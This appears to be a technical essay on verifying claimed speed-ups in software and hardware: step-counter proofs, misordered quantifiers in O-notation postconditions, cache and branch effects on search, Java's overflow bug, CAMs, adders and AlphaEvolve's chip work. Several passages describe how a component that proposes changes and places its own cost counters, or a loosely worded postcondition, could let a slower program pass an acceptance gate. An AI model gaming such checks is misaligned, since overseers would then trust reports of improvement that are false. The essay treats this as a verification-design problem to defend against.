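A proved bound on a step counter limits a program's running time only if the counter includes all the program's work. An AdaCore article illustrates this with selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and moves it to the front. Sorting n items this way takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million items. The article adds a ghost counter to the main loop and proves that the counter never exceeds n, which makes the sort appear to run in linear time. The verifier made no error, because the assertion about the counter is true, but the counter omits the loop inside the separate function that finds the smallest item.

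Every forgotten cost increment makes an upper bound easier to prove, and a program with no increments has a proven cost of zero. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this risk. It describes a library of formalised computer science for the Lean proof assistant, which includes a type, TimeM, that pairs the result of a computation with its cost. When one computation follows another, their costs are added, and the programmer writes a "tick" wherever the cost should rise by 1. The library's merge sort ticks once for each comparison, and a theorem limits the total to n times log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up, or 20 million for a million items. Splitting the list into halves has no tick, which is fine for a theorem about comparisons but would be wrong for one about running time.

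The danger grows when the component that proposes a change also places the ticks. It would be safer for the gate to insert them by a fixed rule. The system that Guéneau and colleagues use has such a rule and automatically deducts credits for every function call and every loop pass. In selection sort, the main loop would then need enough credits to cover each search for the smallest item, and a number of credits linear in the number of items would be too small.

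In *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified*, Firsov (2026) describes a simple computer in Lean whose interpreter counts every instruction, so every part of a computation is counted. The program he verified maintains a sequence of elements and reports which of two comes first. He proved that every insertion, deletion and query takes at most a fixed number of steps, however long the sequence is. The proof is about 78,000 lines long.

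Proving the number of steps isn't enough by itself, because the machine adds or compares two whole numbers of any size in one step. Firsov points out that this makes the problem easy. A program can give each element a number between those of its neighbours and answer any query by comparing two numbers. After a thousand insertions at the same spot, the numbers may be a thousand binary digits long, yet each comparison still counts as one step. So he also proved a limit on the size of every number the program computes. For the millionth operation, the limit is 3,718 bits. "Constant time" here means a fixed number of steps on a machine that handles numbers of that length in one step, whereas an ordinary 64-bit processor would need 59 machine words to store one. The machine also creates a zero-filled array of any size in one step.

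Firsov's experience suggests that proving step counts uncovers real mistakes. While writing a pen-and-paper proof, before the Lean version, he found one step-count bug and two gaps in his design that extensive testing had missed. He also found that an earlier published proof had miscounted insertions by a constant factor. Its O(log n) bound still held after the correction, but a claim about trading space for time did not.

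### One constant for every length

A theorem about running time can be worthless even when its proof counts every step correctly. One example is the following argument that linear search takes constant time. With no records left, the search does a fixed amount of work, which is O(1). With n records, it makes one comparison, which is O(1), and then searches the remaining n − 1 records, which is O(1) by induction. Since O(1) + O(1) = O(1), linear search is O(1) for lists of every length.

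Guéneau and colleagues present the same argument for binary search and trace the mistake to the order of two phrases. To call a search O(1) is to claim this:

- There is a constant c such that, for every list, the search takes at most c steps.

The induction proves only this:

- For every list, there is a constant c such that the search takes at most c steps.

The second statement is true of any program that always stops. For a list of a million records we can choose c = 1,000,001, and for a longer list we can choose a larger c. The notation hides this because it never shows the constant. Each use of O(1) + O(1) = O(1) replaces c with a larger constant, and a million uses can make it a million times larger.

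Their own specification avoids this by naming the cost function before the inputs. It states that there is a function f in O(log n) such that, for every array, target and range, f(j − i) credits are enough for the search. Since f comes first, nobody can adjust it to suit a particular array. The explicit formula 3 log₂ n + 4 would be more informative, but if a later version of the search needed 3 log₂ n + 5, every proof that relied on the old formula would have to change. That is substantial work for a system that keeps replacing its own parts. It might be sensible to let other proofs depend on the O(log n) statement and to give the acceptance gate the explicit formula.

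The final theorem of the Dafny proof appears to have its phrases in the wrong order. Morshtein and colleagues do not discuss this, but anyone can check it against the definitions they print. Their method ends with a postcondition, a statement that is guaranteed to hold whenever the method returns. For a list of length n and a search that took t passes, the postcondition is IsOLog2n(n, t), and it rests on two definitions:

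- IsOLog2n(n, t) holds if there is a function f such that t ≤ f(n) and IsLog2(f) holds.
- IsLog2(f) holds if there are natural numbers c and n₀ such that, for every m, if 0 < n₀ ≤ m then f(m) ≤ c × log₂ m.

The postcondition applies after the search has ended, when n and t are fixed numbers, so we can choose f to fit them. Let f be the constant function that always equals t. Then t ≤ f(n) is true. IsLog2(f) is also true, with c = t and n₀ = 2, because log₂ m is at least 1 for every m ≥ 2, so f(m) = t ≤ t × log₂ m. IsOLog2n(n, t) is therefore true for every n and every t. Even a linear search that makes 1,000,000 passes to search a million records meets this "logarithmic" postcondition, because f can be the constant function 1,000,000.

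IsLog2 seems to have a separate fault. Natural numbers in Dafny include zero, and if n₀ = 0, the condition 0 < n₀ is false. An "if A then B" statement is true whenever A is false, so IsLog2 holds for every function, including m and 2ᵐ. The mathematical definition in Morshtein and colleagues' text requires n₀ to be positive, but the Dafny version only places that requirement inside the "if". Repairing the theorem would require both moving f to the front and changing the definition to demand a positive n₀.

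The body of the proof establishes a stronger result than its postcondition states. Before Dafny can apply the last lemma, it has to prove t ≤ 2 log₂(n + 1) + 1, which is a true logarithmic bound because the constants are the same for every list. However, Dafny uses only a method's postcondition when it verifies code that calls the method, so proofs about a larger program cannot use this bound. Making the inequality the postcondition would solve the problem. Currently, a gate that required IsOLog2n of every new search would accept a change from binary search back to linear search.

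Young's ACL2 definition of a logarithmic number of steps has a similar weakness. It lets us choose c and n₀ after the list is fixed. If we choose an n₀ greater than the list's length, the condition never applies, so any program satisfies it. But the constants Young used in the proof, 51 and 26, do not depend on the list, so his proof contains a stronger result than his definition requires.

### Judging a proof of this kind

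The quickest check is to replace the new program with one that is known to be slow. If the theorem would still hold for linear search with a counter in its loop, it is no evidence of speed. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the postcondition above. Other questions take longer:

1. Do all constants and cost functions come before the words "for every list"? If they come after, the theorem may be true of any program that stops.
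2. Does the theorem give its constants? Without them, nobody can calculate at which lengths the new program beats a proven lower bound for the old one.
3. Who placed the counter, and what adds to it? Calls to other functions deserve the most attention, along with any work that happens before the counting starts, such as sorting the records.
4. How large can the numbers get? If the program can build very long ones, a step count needs a bound on their length beside it.
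5. Which inputs does the theorem cover? Young's exact formula applies only to targets that are in the list.
6. Is the theorem about the program that the system will run? TBS is a copy of the search made for the proof, and the bound on it would be useless without the invariant that connects it to the real loop. A compiler may change the program again afterwards.
7. What does the proof take for granted? Proof checkers accept additional axioms, and a false one can make any bound provable. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and Firsov's development uses only the standard ones.

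A program can answer some of these questions by listing the axioms, placing the ticks by a fixed rule and rejecting theorems that lack explicit constants. It is harder to judge whether the counted operations are the ones that matter, because that depends on what the system is for.

### How much of the work is automatic

Guéneau and colleagues automated the bookkeeping, but a person still had to guess that the bound had the form a log₂ n + b. They wrote that the automatic methods available in 2018 inferred polynomial bounds. The best polynomial bound on binary search's logarithmic number of steps is linear, so a tool restricted to such bounds would put the correct program and the faulty one in the same class.

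Shared libraries have since reduced the preparatory work. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) reports that other projects already use CSLib's common definitions to formalise algorithms with time bounds. Barrett and colleagues note that the tick method cannot directly prove that no algorithm solves a problem faster than a given bound. They plan to add explicit models of machines and queries for such proofs.

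Language models can now write long proofs about difficult algorithms. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow that produced machine-checked proofs up to almost ten thousand lines long, for algorithms in areas such as graph theory, sorting and geometry. The workflow produced a complete proof for every algorithm attempted except one, whose unfinished proof had reached 16,658 lines and 460 lemmas. The work took several months, and without a controlled comparison with proofs written in the usual way, it is hard to judge how much effort the models saved.

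In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design an algorithm and prove a bound on its running time. Each problem was to find the best input to an unknown function, which the algorithm could learn about only by querying it. Running time was measured as the expected number of queries. Each run started from random search, with a bound of O(2ⁿ). The model proposed a new algorithm, wrote it in Lean, and defined a potential function that measures the distance to the goal. If the distance starts at Z and each query reduces it by at least ε on average, the expected number of queries is at most Z/ε. Lean checked each formal step, and nobody compared the algorithms by running them.

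Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 ended with a bound that Lean accepted. The two open-weight models that Lehre tried, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Gemma 4, did not complete the process. When Lehre removed the division into stages and requested a design and a proof together, the agent produced either a copy of random search or an incomplete proof. Each finished run can serve as the starting point for another, and two runs continued in this way for three and five generations. The gain from one generation to the next is in the proven bound, and it may be larger or smaller than the gain in actual queries, for the reasons given in the previous section.

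Only 9 of the 12 successful runs produced a polynomial bound that did not depend on computation outside the queries. The cost model does not count such computation, so an algorithm can have a low proven bound and still do an enormous amount of work between queries.

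## From counted steps to time on a real processor

A proof that binary search needs at most 20 comparisons for a million records counts all comparisons equally. On a real processor, one comparison can take dozens of times as long as another, depending on where the record is stored and which instructions came before.

*Array Layouts for Comparison-Based Searching* (Khuong and Morin, 2015) measures searches on an Intel 4790K desktop processor. The processor runs at 4 billion cycles per second and executes very roughly one instruction per cycle. Reading a number from a distant place in main memory takes about 20 nanoseconds, or 80 cycles. The processor avoids most of these waits by keeping copies of recently used data in caches, which are smaller, faster memories. Each read from main memory brings in the surrounding 64 bytes, called a cache line, which can hold 16 numbers of 4 bytes each.

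Linear search benefits from both features. Each cache line supplies 16 comparisons, and the processor detects the forward movement and loads the next lines before the program needs them. Binary search jumps around too irregularly for the processor to load lines ahead in this way. Its first comparisons are fast because every search reads the same few records near the top of the decision tree, and its last few are fast because they fall within one or two cache lines. Each comparison in between can make the program wait for data. By Khuong and Morin's analysis, a search of about a billion numbers on this processor waits for main memory about 10 times on average.

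Branches also cause delays. The processor works on many instructions at once, so it has to start on the next ones before a comparison has finished. It predicts the result, and if the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and loses about 20 cycles. In a long linear search, the prediction "not found yet, continue" is right every time except the last. Binary search minimises the number of comparisons by splitting the range evenly, but this makes the two results of each comparison about equally likely. Each result is then as hard as possible to predict, and about half of the predictions are wrong.

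Programmers can avoid the prediction with a conditional move, an instruction that keeps one of two values depending on a comparison, without changing which instruction comes next. Khuong and Morin found that this branch-free binary search was about twice as fast as the ordinary version on 65,536 numbers, but slower on lists of more than about 4 million. In the ordinary version, a processor that predicts correctly starts fetching the next record early, while in the branch-free version it has to wait for each comparison to finish. To test this explanation, they ran both versions on an Atom 330, a processor that does not predict branches, and the branch-free version was faster at every size. Counting comparisons would not have shown the reversal, because both programs halve the list in the same way.

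### Where the ranking changes

Vector instructions help linear search further by comparing the target with several numbers at once. In *An Eight-Dimensional Systematic Evaluation of Optimized Search Algorithms on Modern Processors*, Schulz, Broneske and Saake (2018) tested many versions of linear and binary search on an Intel Xeon server processor, using 32-bit numbers. For lists of up to 48 numbers, the fastest was a linear search that compares eight numbers per instruction and always reads the whole list. For 48 numbers, it makes six vector comparisons, while binary search needs up to six ordinary ones. Counting each vector comparison as one step would therefore put the crossover in about the right place, though partly by luck, because the count still ignores caches and branches.

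Ternary search, which divides the list into three parts in each round, was the fastest method on lists from 49 numbers up to 268 million, the largest size tested. It beat binary search even though it makes up to two comparisons per round, or about a quarter more in total. It is probably faster because the two reads in a round do not depend on each other, so the processor can wait for both at the same time.

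Simpler programs give a different crossover. The Incredible Holk's *when slow algorithms are faster* (2019) timed a plain linear search against a plain binary search on lists of integers, and binary search became faster above about 80. The main changes in ranking from these measurements are:

| Change in ranking | List size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary search overtakes vector linear search | 49 | Schulz and colleagues |
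| Plain binary search overtakes plain linear search | about 80 | The Incredible Holk |
| Ordinary binary search overtakes the branch-free version | about 131,000 | Schulz and colleagues |
| The same change on another processor | about 4 million | Khuong and Morin |
| Binary search with an uneven split overtakes the even split | about 8 million | Schulz and colleagues |

The third and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 32, although both processors have 256 kilobytes of second-level cache per core. Schulz and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones from an older Intel processor and found that the crossover points for binary and ternary search had moved by factors of four to eight. They conclude that these points must be remeasured for each processor design.

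The uneven version in the last row of the table splits the list in the ratio 3 to 5, so a search of 16.8 million numbers can take about 35 comparisons instead of 25. It was still faster on very large lists because of how caches place data. Data from each address can go into only a few places in the cache, and an even split uses addresses that share the same places, so their data repeatedly displace one another. When most lookups were for a small set of numbers, the uneven version was already faster on lists of about 262,000 numbers.

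Measurements conflict on whether linear search is ever worth using. Khuong reports on his blog that binary search is almost always preferable when the data is already in the cache. But *BS-tree* (2025) reports that linear search is better on small arrays, and that a vector search counting the smaller numbers is seven times as fast as binary search on sixteen 64-bit numbers. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each program was written, since a carefully tuned binary search is harder to beat than a plain one. The programming language also matters. In *Binary Search Variants*, Dasdan (2026) benchmarked several versions of binary search and found that they ranked differently in Python than in C.

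The comparison count predicts running time better when each comparison is slow. *Beautiful Branchless Binary Search* (Probably Dance, 2023) presents a branch-free search that makes more comparisons than the C++ standard library's version. It is fast on numbers but slower than the library's version on text strings, where each extra comparison takes much longer.

A program can also store the records in a different order. The Eytzinger layout puts the middle record first, then the two records that a binary search might read next, then the four after that. The list 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31, 40 becomes 17, 8, 31, 3, 12, 25, 40. A search makes the same comparisons as before, but the records it may need a few steps later lie next to each other, so the program can fetch them early. Khuong and Morin found this layout fastest for large lists. Their best programs took half to two-thirds as long as the C++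 library's binary search.

The measured times leave out rearranging the list, but rearranging 100 million numbers takes less time than 2 million searches. The loss of sorted order is a more serious problem for a self-improving system. Algorithmica's *Binary Search*, which reports speedups of up to four times from similar methods, notes that this keeps the new search from being a drop-in replacement. Any other component that reads the records in order would need a second, sorted copy or new code.

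### The overflow in Java's binary search

Real processors also differ from the usual cost model in their arithmetic. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a bug in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. The program keeps the first and last positions of the remaining range in two variables, low and high, and computes the middle like this:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
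```

For mathematical integers, this is the average rounded down, and the algorithm is correct. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the sum of low and high is larger, it wraps around to a negative number.

The smallest list on which this can happen has 2³⁰ + 1 records, or 1,073,741,825. (Bloch rounds the threshold to 2³⁰.) If the target is the last record, the search goes right for 30 rounds, until only that record remains and low and high both equal 1,073,741,824. Their sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than the maximum, so Java computes −2,147,483,648. Half of that is −1,073,741,824, which is not a position in any list, and the program stops with an error. In C, the same mistake makes the program access memory outside the list, with unpredictable results.

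The bug was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained it for two decades, in a version that Bentley had proved correct and tested. His proof assumed that the line sets the middle to the average of the two ends, which is not always true in the program because its integers have a fixed size and the sum of the two ends can overflow.

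This fault can make the new program crash on a list of 1.1 billion records, which the linear search it replaces handles correctly because it never adds two positions. A proof over mathematical integers would still establish that the programs are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every permitted input. *A survey of binary search* mentions a long debate over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. An acceptance gate doesn't have to settle the question, because the installed program fails either way.

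Bloch's suggested repair is low + (high − low) / 2. In the example above, this gives 1,073,741,824 + 0, and no intermediate result is larger than high. His first repair for C added two signed numbers and reinterpreted the result as unsigned, but the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so he corrected it in 2008. A proof about a C program therefore has to follow the rules of the language as well as the behaviour of the processor.

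Bloch concluded that a proof isn't sufficient and that programs need testing too. That is good advice, but testing would probably not have found this bug, because few people test a search on a billion records. A proof that treated the program's integers as 32-bit numbers would have failed at the faulty line.

A proof that a search cannot overflow is easy to get slightly wrong. Dasdan verified his searches in Dafny, whose ordinary integers have no upper limit, so he requires the length of the list to fit into 32 bits and asserts that low + (high − low) / 2 does too. He writes that verifying this assertion guarantees immunity to the overflow. His program is immune, but the assertion isn't enough to show it. With unlimited integers, the faulty formula, (low + high) / 2, gives the same number as the safe one, so it would satisfy the same assertion even though its intermediate sum, low + high,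 can overflow on a real processor. A gate should require a bound on every intermediate result, or an integer type with a built-in limit so that the verifier adds these checks itself.

### From source code to compiler instructions

The proofs in the previous section counted loop passes and function calls in the source code. They assume that each pass takes at most a fixed amount of time and that the compiler adds no work that grows with the list. Under these assumptions, the running time is at most the count times a constant that depends on the compiler and the machine.

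Some proofs cover programs in a form closer to machine code. Haslbeck (2021), in *Verified Quantitative Analysis of Imperative Algorithms*, presents a method developed partly with Peter Lammich for programs in the language of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. This language lies between source code and machine code. The method uses time credits in several currencies, so that additions and memory reads, for example, can be counted separately. The user first proves a bound for an abstract algorithm, then replaces its operations with LLVM code and converts the bound to match. The Isabelle proof assistant checks that the final program keeps to the converted bound.

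For example, an abstract binary search of a million records might need at most 20 midpoints, 20 reads and 20 comparisons. With Bloch's repaired formula, each midpoint becomes a subtraction, a halving and an addition. The bound on the final program then lists 20 of each separately, so someone who knows that a division takes longer than an addition on a particular processor can weight the counts differently without redoing the proof.

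Such a theorem still assumes that LLVM translates the program into machine code correctly and without making it slower. No fixed table of instruction times is accurate on a modern processor, because the time for a read depends on the cache and the time for a branch depends on whether the processor predicted it correctly. Haslbeck's method also proves only upper bounds.

Compiler researchers already treat proving equivalence and assessing speed as separate tasks. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, study rules that replace a few LLVM instructions with ones meant to run faster, such as a multiplication by 8 with a shift by three places. They warn that a correct replacement can make a program slower, and that estimating speed from a fixed value for each instruction can misidentify which replacements do so. One tool checks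 that the new instructions preserve the meaning of the old ones, and a second estimates the number of cycles from a model of a particular processor. With a faulty processor model, a slower program could pass this second check.

### Bounds on physical time

Worst-case execution time analysis aims to guarantee an upper limit on the number of cycles a program takes. Engineers use it for systems with hard deadlines, such as a car's brake controller. The analysis starts from machine code and a limit on the number of passes through each loop. A proof like those in the previous section can supply the loop limits. The analysis uses a model of the processor to find the maximum number of cycles for each stretch of code, then looks for the path through the program with the highest total.

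On a simple processor without caches or branch prediction, bounding the running time can be almost as easy as counting steps. If one pass of binary search takes at most 14 cycles and starting and finishing take 10, a search of a million records takes at most 20 × 14 + 10 = 290 cycles. At 100 million cycles per second, that is 2.9 microseconds. The bound holds if the processor behaves as the model describes and no other program interrupts the search.

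On a modern processor, the time an instruction takes depends on what happened before it. The analysis has to consider every possible state of the caches and the branch predictor, including changes made by programs on other cores that share a cache. Manufacturers often don't publish enough detail to model these parts exactly. Assuming the worst case for each instruction separately isn't always safe, because a processor that reorders instructions can finish later when one piece of data arrives sooner.

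Even where a safe bound exists, it may be very loose. A million 4-byte numbers fit into the largest cache of Khuong and Morin's processor, so after enough searches, a lookup no longer has to wait for main memory. If this cannot be assumed, the bound must include about 17 waits, because only the last few of the 20 comparisons share a cache line. At 80 cycles each, these waits add 1,360 cycles to the bound that most searches would not need.

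As with step counts, two upper bounds are not enough to rank two programs. Suppose the analysis guarantees at most 900 cycles for a linear search of a short list and 1,500 for a binary search, but their true maximums are 600 and 300. A gate that chose the program with the lower bound would keep the linear search, which is slower in the worst case but has a tighter bound because its memory reads are easier to predict. An operator with a deadline of 1,000 cycles might still prefer the linear search, since only it is proven to meet the deadline.

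For long lists, even a crude lower bound on the old program's time may be enough to show which program is faster. To search a million numbers for one that is missing, a linear search that compares eight at a time needs 125,000 vector comparisons. Even at four comparisons per cycle, that takes over 31,000 cycles. A pessimistic estimate for binary search is about 2,100 cycles, including 17 waits for memory, 20 failed branch predictions and a few hundred cycles for the instructions. These rough figures aren't a proof, but a gap of about fifteen times leaves a lot of room for error. For a list of 60 numbers, the same method gives a lower bound of only two cycles for linear search, which is too low to show which program is faster.

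### Proving the answers and measuring the time

For most software, the practical approach is to prove that the new program gives the same answers and that its step count grows more slowly, and to measure its running time. The proof of equivalence should use the real program's number types. The measurement should use the same processor, compiler, list sizes and lookups as the deployed system, and the gate should record these conditions with the result.

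Schulz and colleagues made 10,000 searches to fill the caches before they started timing, and ran nothing else on the machine. They note that other programs would compete for the caches in normal use. Their results therefore apply better to a database that makes millions of lookups in a row than to a system that makes one lookup every few seconds between other tasks, because those tasks may push the list out of the cache before the next lookup.

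Measurements also cover only the cases tried. Boing Boing's *A computer scientist beat textbook binary search by more than 2x* describes a search by Daniel Lemire that executes more instructions than binary search but runs many of them in parallel. He tested it on lists of 2 to 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, on one Apple and one Intel processor. Anyone considering it for millions of longer numbers, such as account numbers, would have to measure it again.

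A program can also combine several search methods. Schulz and colleagues suggest starting with ternary search, switching to binary search as the range shrinks, and finishing with linear search when a few dozen numbers remain. The designer can prove such a program correct for every switching point, then choose the points by measuring running time. A poor choice would slow the program but could not produce a wrong answer, and after a change of processor the system would only have to repeat the measurement.

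## Proving that a hardware change is an improvement

A system that can change its hardware as well as its programs can also speed up the search by storing the account numbers in a content-addressable memory (CAM), which compares the target with every stored number at once. A CAM takes a number and returns its position, the reverse of ordinary memory, which returns the number stored at a given position.

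*Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts that all CAMs share. Cells store the bits of a key and compare them with the bits of the target, and a match line combines the results for the whole key. In a common design, any mismatched cell discharges the line. If the CAM holds 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31 and 40 and the target is 31, only the sixth line stays charged, and an encoder outputs its position, 6. The records don't have to be sorted, so adding one takes a single write to a free entry. If several lines stay charged, an encoder that picks the lowest position returns the first match, as linear search does.

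Pagiamtzis and Sheikholeslami (2006), in *Content-Addressable Memory (CAM) Circuits and Architectures*, say that a lookup takes a single clock cycle and that power consumption is the main design problem. Almost every key differs from the target, so a lookup among a million keys discharges 999,999 match lines, which the circuit must recharge before the next lookup. *TCAM-SSD* (2024) notes that in CAMs that allow wildcard bits, each added entry increases both idle power and the power each search needs. Li, Guo and Xin (2026), in *Reliable Associative Lookup in Content-Addressable Memory*, say that a CAM built from SRAM, the fast memory used in processor caches, also takes up two to five times the area of ordinary SRAM.

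For a million 32-bit numbers, the two methods compare like this:

| | Binary search in ordinary SRAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup steps | up to 20 | 1 |
| Bit comparisons per lookup | up to 640 | 32 million |
| Relative area of the memory | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Work to add a record | about 500,000 moves on average | 1 write |

The energy per lookup differs by less than a factor of 50,000, because binary search also spends energy on fetching 20 records. The single step also takes longer than it seems to, because the wires that carry the target have to reach every key, and an encoder for a million match lines needs about 19 levels of two-input gates. The encoder's delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, though each gate delay is much shorter than a memory read.

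Whether the CAM is an improvement depends on how much area and energy its speed is worth. A network router that looks up an address for every packet may need the CAM, but a battery-powered device that makes a few lookups an hour would probably do better with binary search.

### Checking that two circuits agree

A new circuit is only worth considering if it still gives the right answers. Chip designers compare it with the old one by equivalence checking, which works as follows:

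1. Connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. Feed each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ.
3. Join all the XOR gates with OR gates. The single output that results is 1 exactly when the circuits disagree somewhere.
4. Translate the combined circuit into a logical formula, and have a solver search for inputs that make the output 1.

If the solver finds inputs on which the circuits differ, an engineer can try out this counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the circuits agree on every input.

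For example, suppose a tiny CAM has two match lines, m₁ and m₂, and a signal e that is 1 when a lookup is in progress. The old circuit reports a hit with three gates, and a proposed one needs only two:

old = (e AND m₁) OR (e AND m₂)

new = e AND (m₁ OR m₂)

If e is 0, both outputs are 0. If e is 1, both equal m₁ OR m₂. Their XOR is therefore 0 for all eight inputs, and the smaller circuit is safe to use. If the proposed circuit had instead been (e AND m₁) OR m₂, with the brackets misplaced, the solver would have found the inputs e = 0 and m₂ = 1, for which the old circuit gives 0 and the new one gives 1. This faulty circuit reports hits when no lookup has been requested. Tests that only perform lookups would miss the fault, because the circuit is correct whenever e is 1.

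Circuits with memory need a stronger statement, because their outputs depend on earlier inputs. Usually, both circuits must produce the same outputs in every clock cycle when they start from matching states. A CAM that replaces a binary search circuit fails this requirement, because it returns its result in the first cycle and the old circuit may return its result in the twentieth. The designer has to prove something weaker, for example that both circuits return the same results in the same order, and then check separately that the rest of the chip can handle an early result.

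### A faster adder

A processor can compare two numbers by using its adder to subtract one from the other, so a faster adder may speed up every step of a search.

The simplest adder works like addition on paper. For position i, with bits aᵢ and bᵢ, one gate computes gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ, which is 1 if the position generates a carry. Another computes pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ, which is 1 if the position passes on a carry that arrives from the right. The carry into the next position is

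cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ),

and the sum bit is pᵢ XOR cᵢ. Each carry has to wait for the one before it. For n-bit numbers, the longest path goes through 2n − 1 gates, which makes 127 for 64 bits.

Carry look-ahead shortens the path by rearranging the formula. Written out for four positions, with AND understood between adjacent symbols, the last carry is

c₄ = g₃ OR p₃(g₂ OR p₂(g₁ OR p₁g₀)).

The rule that made the hit circuit smaller also turns this into

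c₄ = (g₃ OR p₃g₂) OR p₃p₂(g₁ OR p₁g₀).

The two bracketed parts do not depend on each other, so the circuit can compute them at the same time. Each covers two positions. Joining single positions into pairs, pairs into fours and so on covers 64 positions in six rounds, and each round adds two gates to the longest path. With one gate at the start to compute g and p and one at the end for the sum, that path has 14 gates instead of 127. For 128-bit numbers, it has 16 instead of 255.

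A version that computes every carry in six rounds gives the same results as the simple adder but uses more gates. By the same counting method, it has 1,091 gates, compared with 317 for the simple adder.

An equivalence checker can use the structure of the two circuits instead of testing every pair of 64-bit numbers, which would be even less feasible than testing Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier. Both circuits contain the carry into each position, so the checker can prove that they agree on c₁, use this to prove that they agree on c₂, and continue to the last position. This works less well when two circuits share few internal signals, and multipliers are notoriously difficult for such checkers.

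### Timing, area and power

Engineers use static timing analysis to estimate how fast a circuit can run. A program adds the gate and wire delays along each path a signal can take between two clock ticks, then subtracts each total from the time available. The remainder is the path's slack. If the slack is negative, the signal may arrive too late and the chip may store a wrong value.

Suppose each gate takes 20 picoseconds and the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds. The simple adder's longest path takes 2,540 picoseconds, so its slack is −1,540. The look-ahead adder's takes 280, so its slack is 720. In a real circuit the difference would be smaller, because carry look-ahead needs longer wires, which add delay.

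The delays come from the manufacturer's models of its parts. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates timing with separate models for slow, typical and fast transistors, and estimates power for several combinations of manufacturing quality, voltage and temperature. It measures area with a program that translates the design into standard cells, the manufacturer's ready-made gates, and adds up their sizes. A gate uses most of its energy when its output changes, so power also depends on the data, and estimating it requires an assumption about what the circuit will be doing.

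A proof checker could verify that 127 gate delays of 20 picoseconds add up to 2,540 picoseconds, but no proof can establish that a gate on a particular chip takes 20 picoseconds when the chip is hot and its supply voltage has dropped. That figure comes from measurements of other chips and the manufacturer's judgement about how much chips made later will vary.

### Faults in the finished chip

An equivalence proof also assumes that each gate computes its function every time. A manufacturing defect can break a gate in one chip but not in the chip next to it on the same wafer. Manufacturers try to catch weak chips by burn-in, running them at high temperature or voltage so that they fail before installation. Chips also age. According to Li and colleagues, the voltage at which SRAM transistors switch can shift by about 100 millivolts over ten years, which reduces the margin for reading and writing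 correctly. Particle strikes can also flip stored bits, and in 5-nanometre chips over 90 per cent of these events flip many adjacent cells.

CAMs are prone to silent data corruption, in which a fault produces a wrong result without any error signal. Ordinary memory stores extra check bits with each number and tests them whenever it reads the number. A CAM reads nothing out during a search, so if one bit of a stored key has flipped, the key fails to match and the CAM reports that the record is absent. In simulations by Li and colleagues, missed matches made up 94 to 99 per cent of CAM errors.

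The rest were false matches. Li and colleagues call these vanishingly improbable, because the damaged key would have to equal the target exactly. That argument holds if the keys are thinly spread over the possible values, but account numbers are often close together. Flipping the last bit of 1000 gives 1001, which may well belong to another customer. The CAM can catch such errors by reading out the matching entry and testing its check bits.

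Whether a false match or a missed match is worse depends on the use. For a proof checker that looks up its lemmas in a CAM, a false match is worse, because a missed match can only block a valid proof. In a buffer that holds data on its way to memory, a missed match is dangerous because the processor then reads an outdated value.

Li and colleagues propose to detect missed matches by storing every key in a code with equally many 1s and 0s. Each lookup then takes two searches of the CAM instead of one. The first compares only the positions where the target's code has a 1, and the second only those where it has a 0. If the target's code is 0110 and the second bit of the stored copy has flipped, the copy reads 0010. It fails the first search but passes the second, and this disagreement reveals the error. A 32-bit key needs at least 36 bits in such a code. The method detects single-bit errors,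 and an extended version detects double-bit errors.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's chips

AI systems have begun to propose changes to the chips they run on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. One target was an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and AlphaEvolve's task was to reduce its area and power without changing what the circuit computes.

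AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Suppose a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and stores the sum in 12 bits. The sum is at most 510, which fits into 9 bits, so the other three are always 0. An equivalence checker can confirm that removing them does not change the result. Other bits may be unnecessary only because of the inputs the software sends. If those inputs never exceed 127, 8 bits are enough for the sum, but the proof must state this limit as an assumption. If a later version of the software sent 200 and 100, it would get 44 instead of 300. In a system that changes both its software and its hardware, the gate would have to check each new program against the assumptions behind the circuits.

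TPU designers validated AlphaEvolve's rewrite. Google DeepMind said that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods", but did not name them or publish figures for the area or power saved. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, adds that tools used later to translate the design into gates independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

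A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that one circuit it proposed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. This suggests a larger contribution than removing a few bits, but the company is describing its own product and again gives no measurements or details of the verification.

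The published speed-ups are for software that runs on such chips. AlphaEvolve changed how a matrix multiplication routine, used to train Gemini, divides large matrices into blocks. Google measured the candidates on real TPUs, using half of the matrix sizes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The routine became 23 per cent faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent, which implies that the routine accounts for only around 5 per cent of training time. According to the paper *AlphaEvolve*, correctness was not in doubt, because the arithmetic stayed the same.

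AlphaEvolve also made a GPU routine for attention, the central operation in most language models, 32 per cent faster. These changes were more substantial, so the evaluators compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

### Lean proofs for circuits

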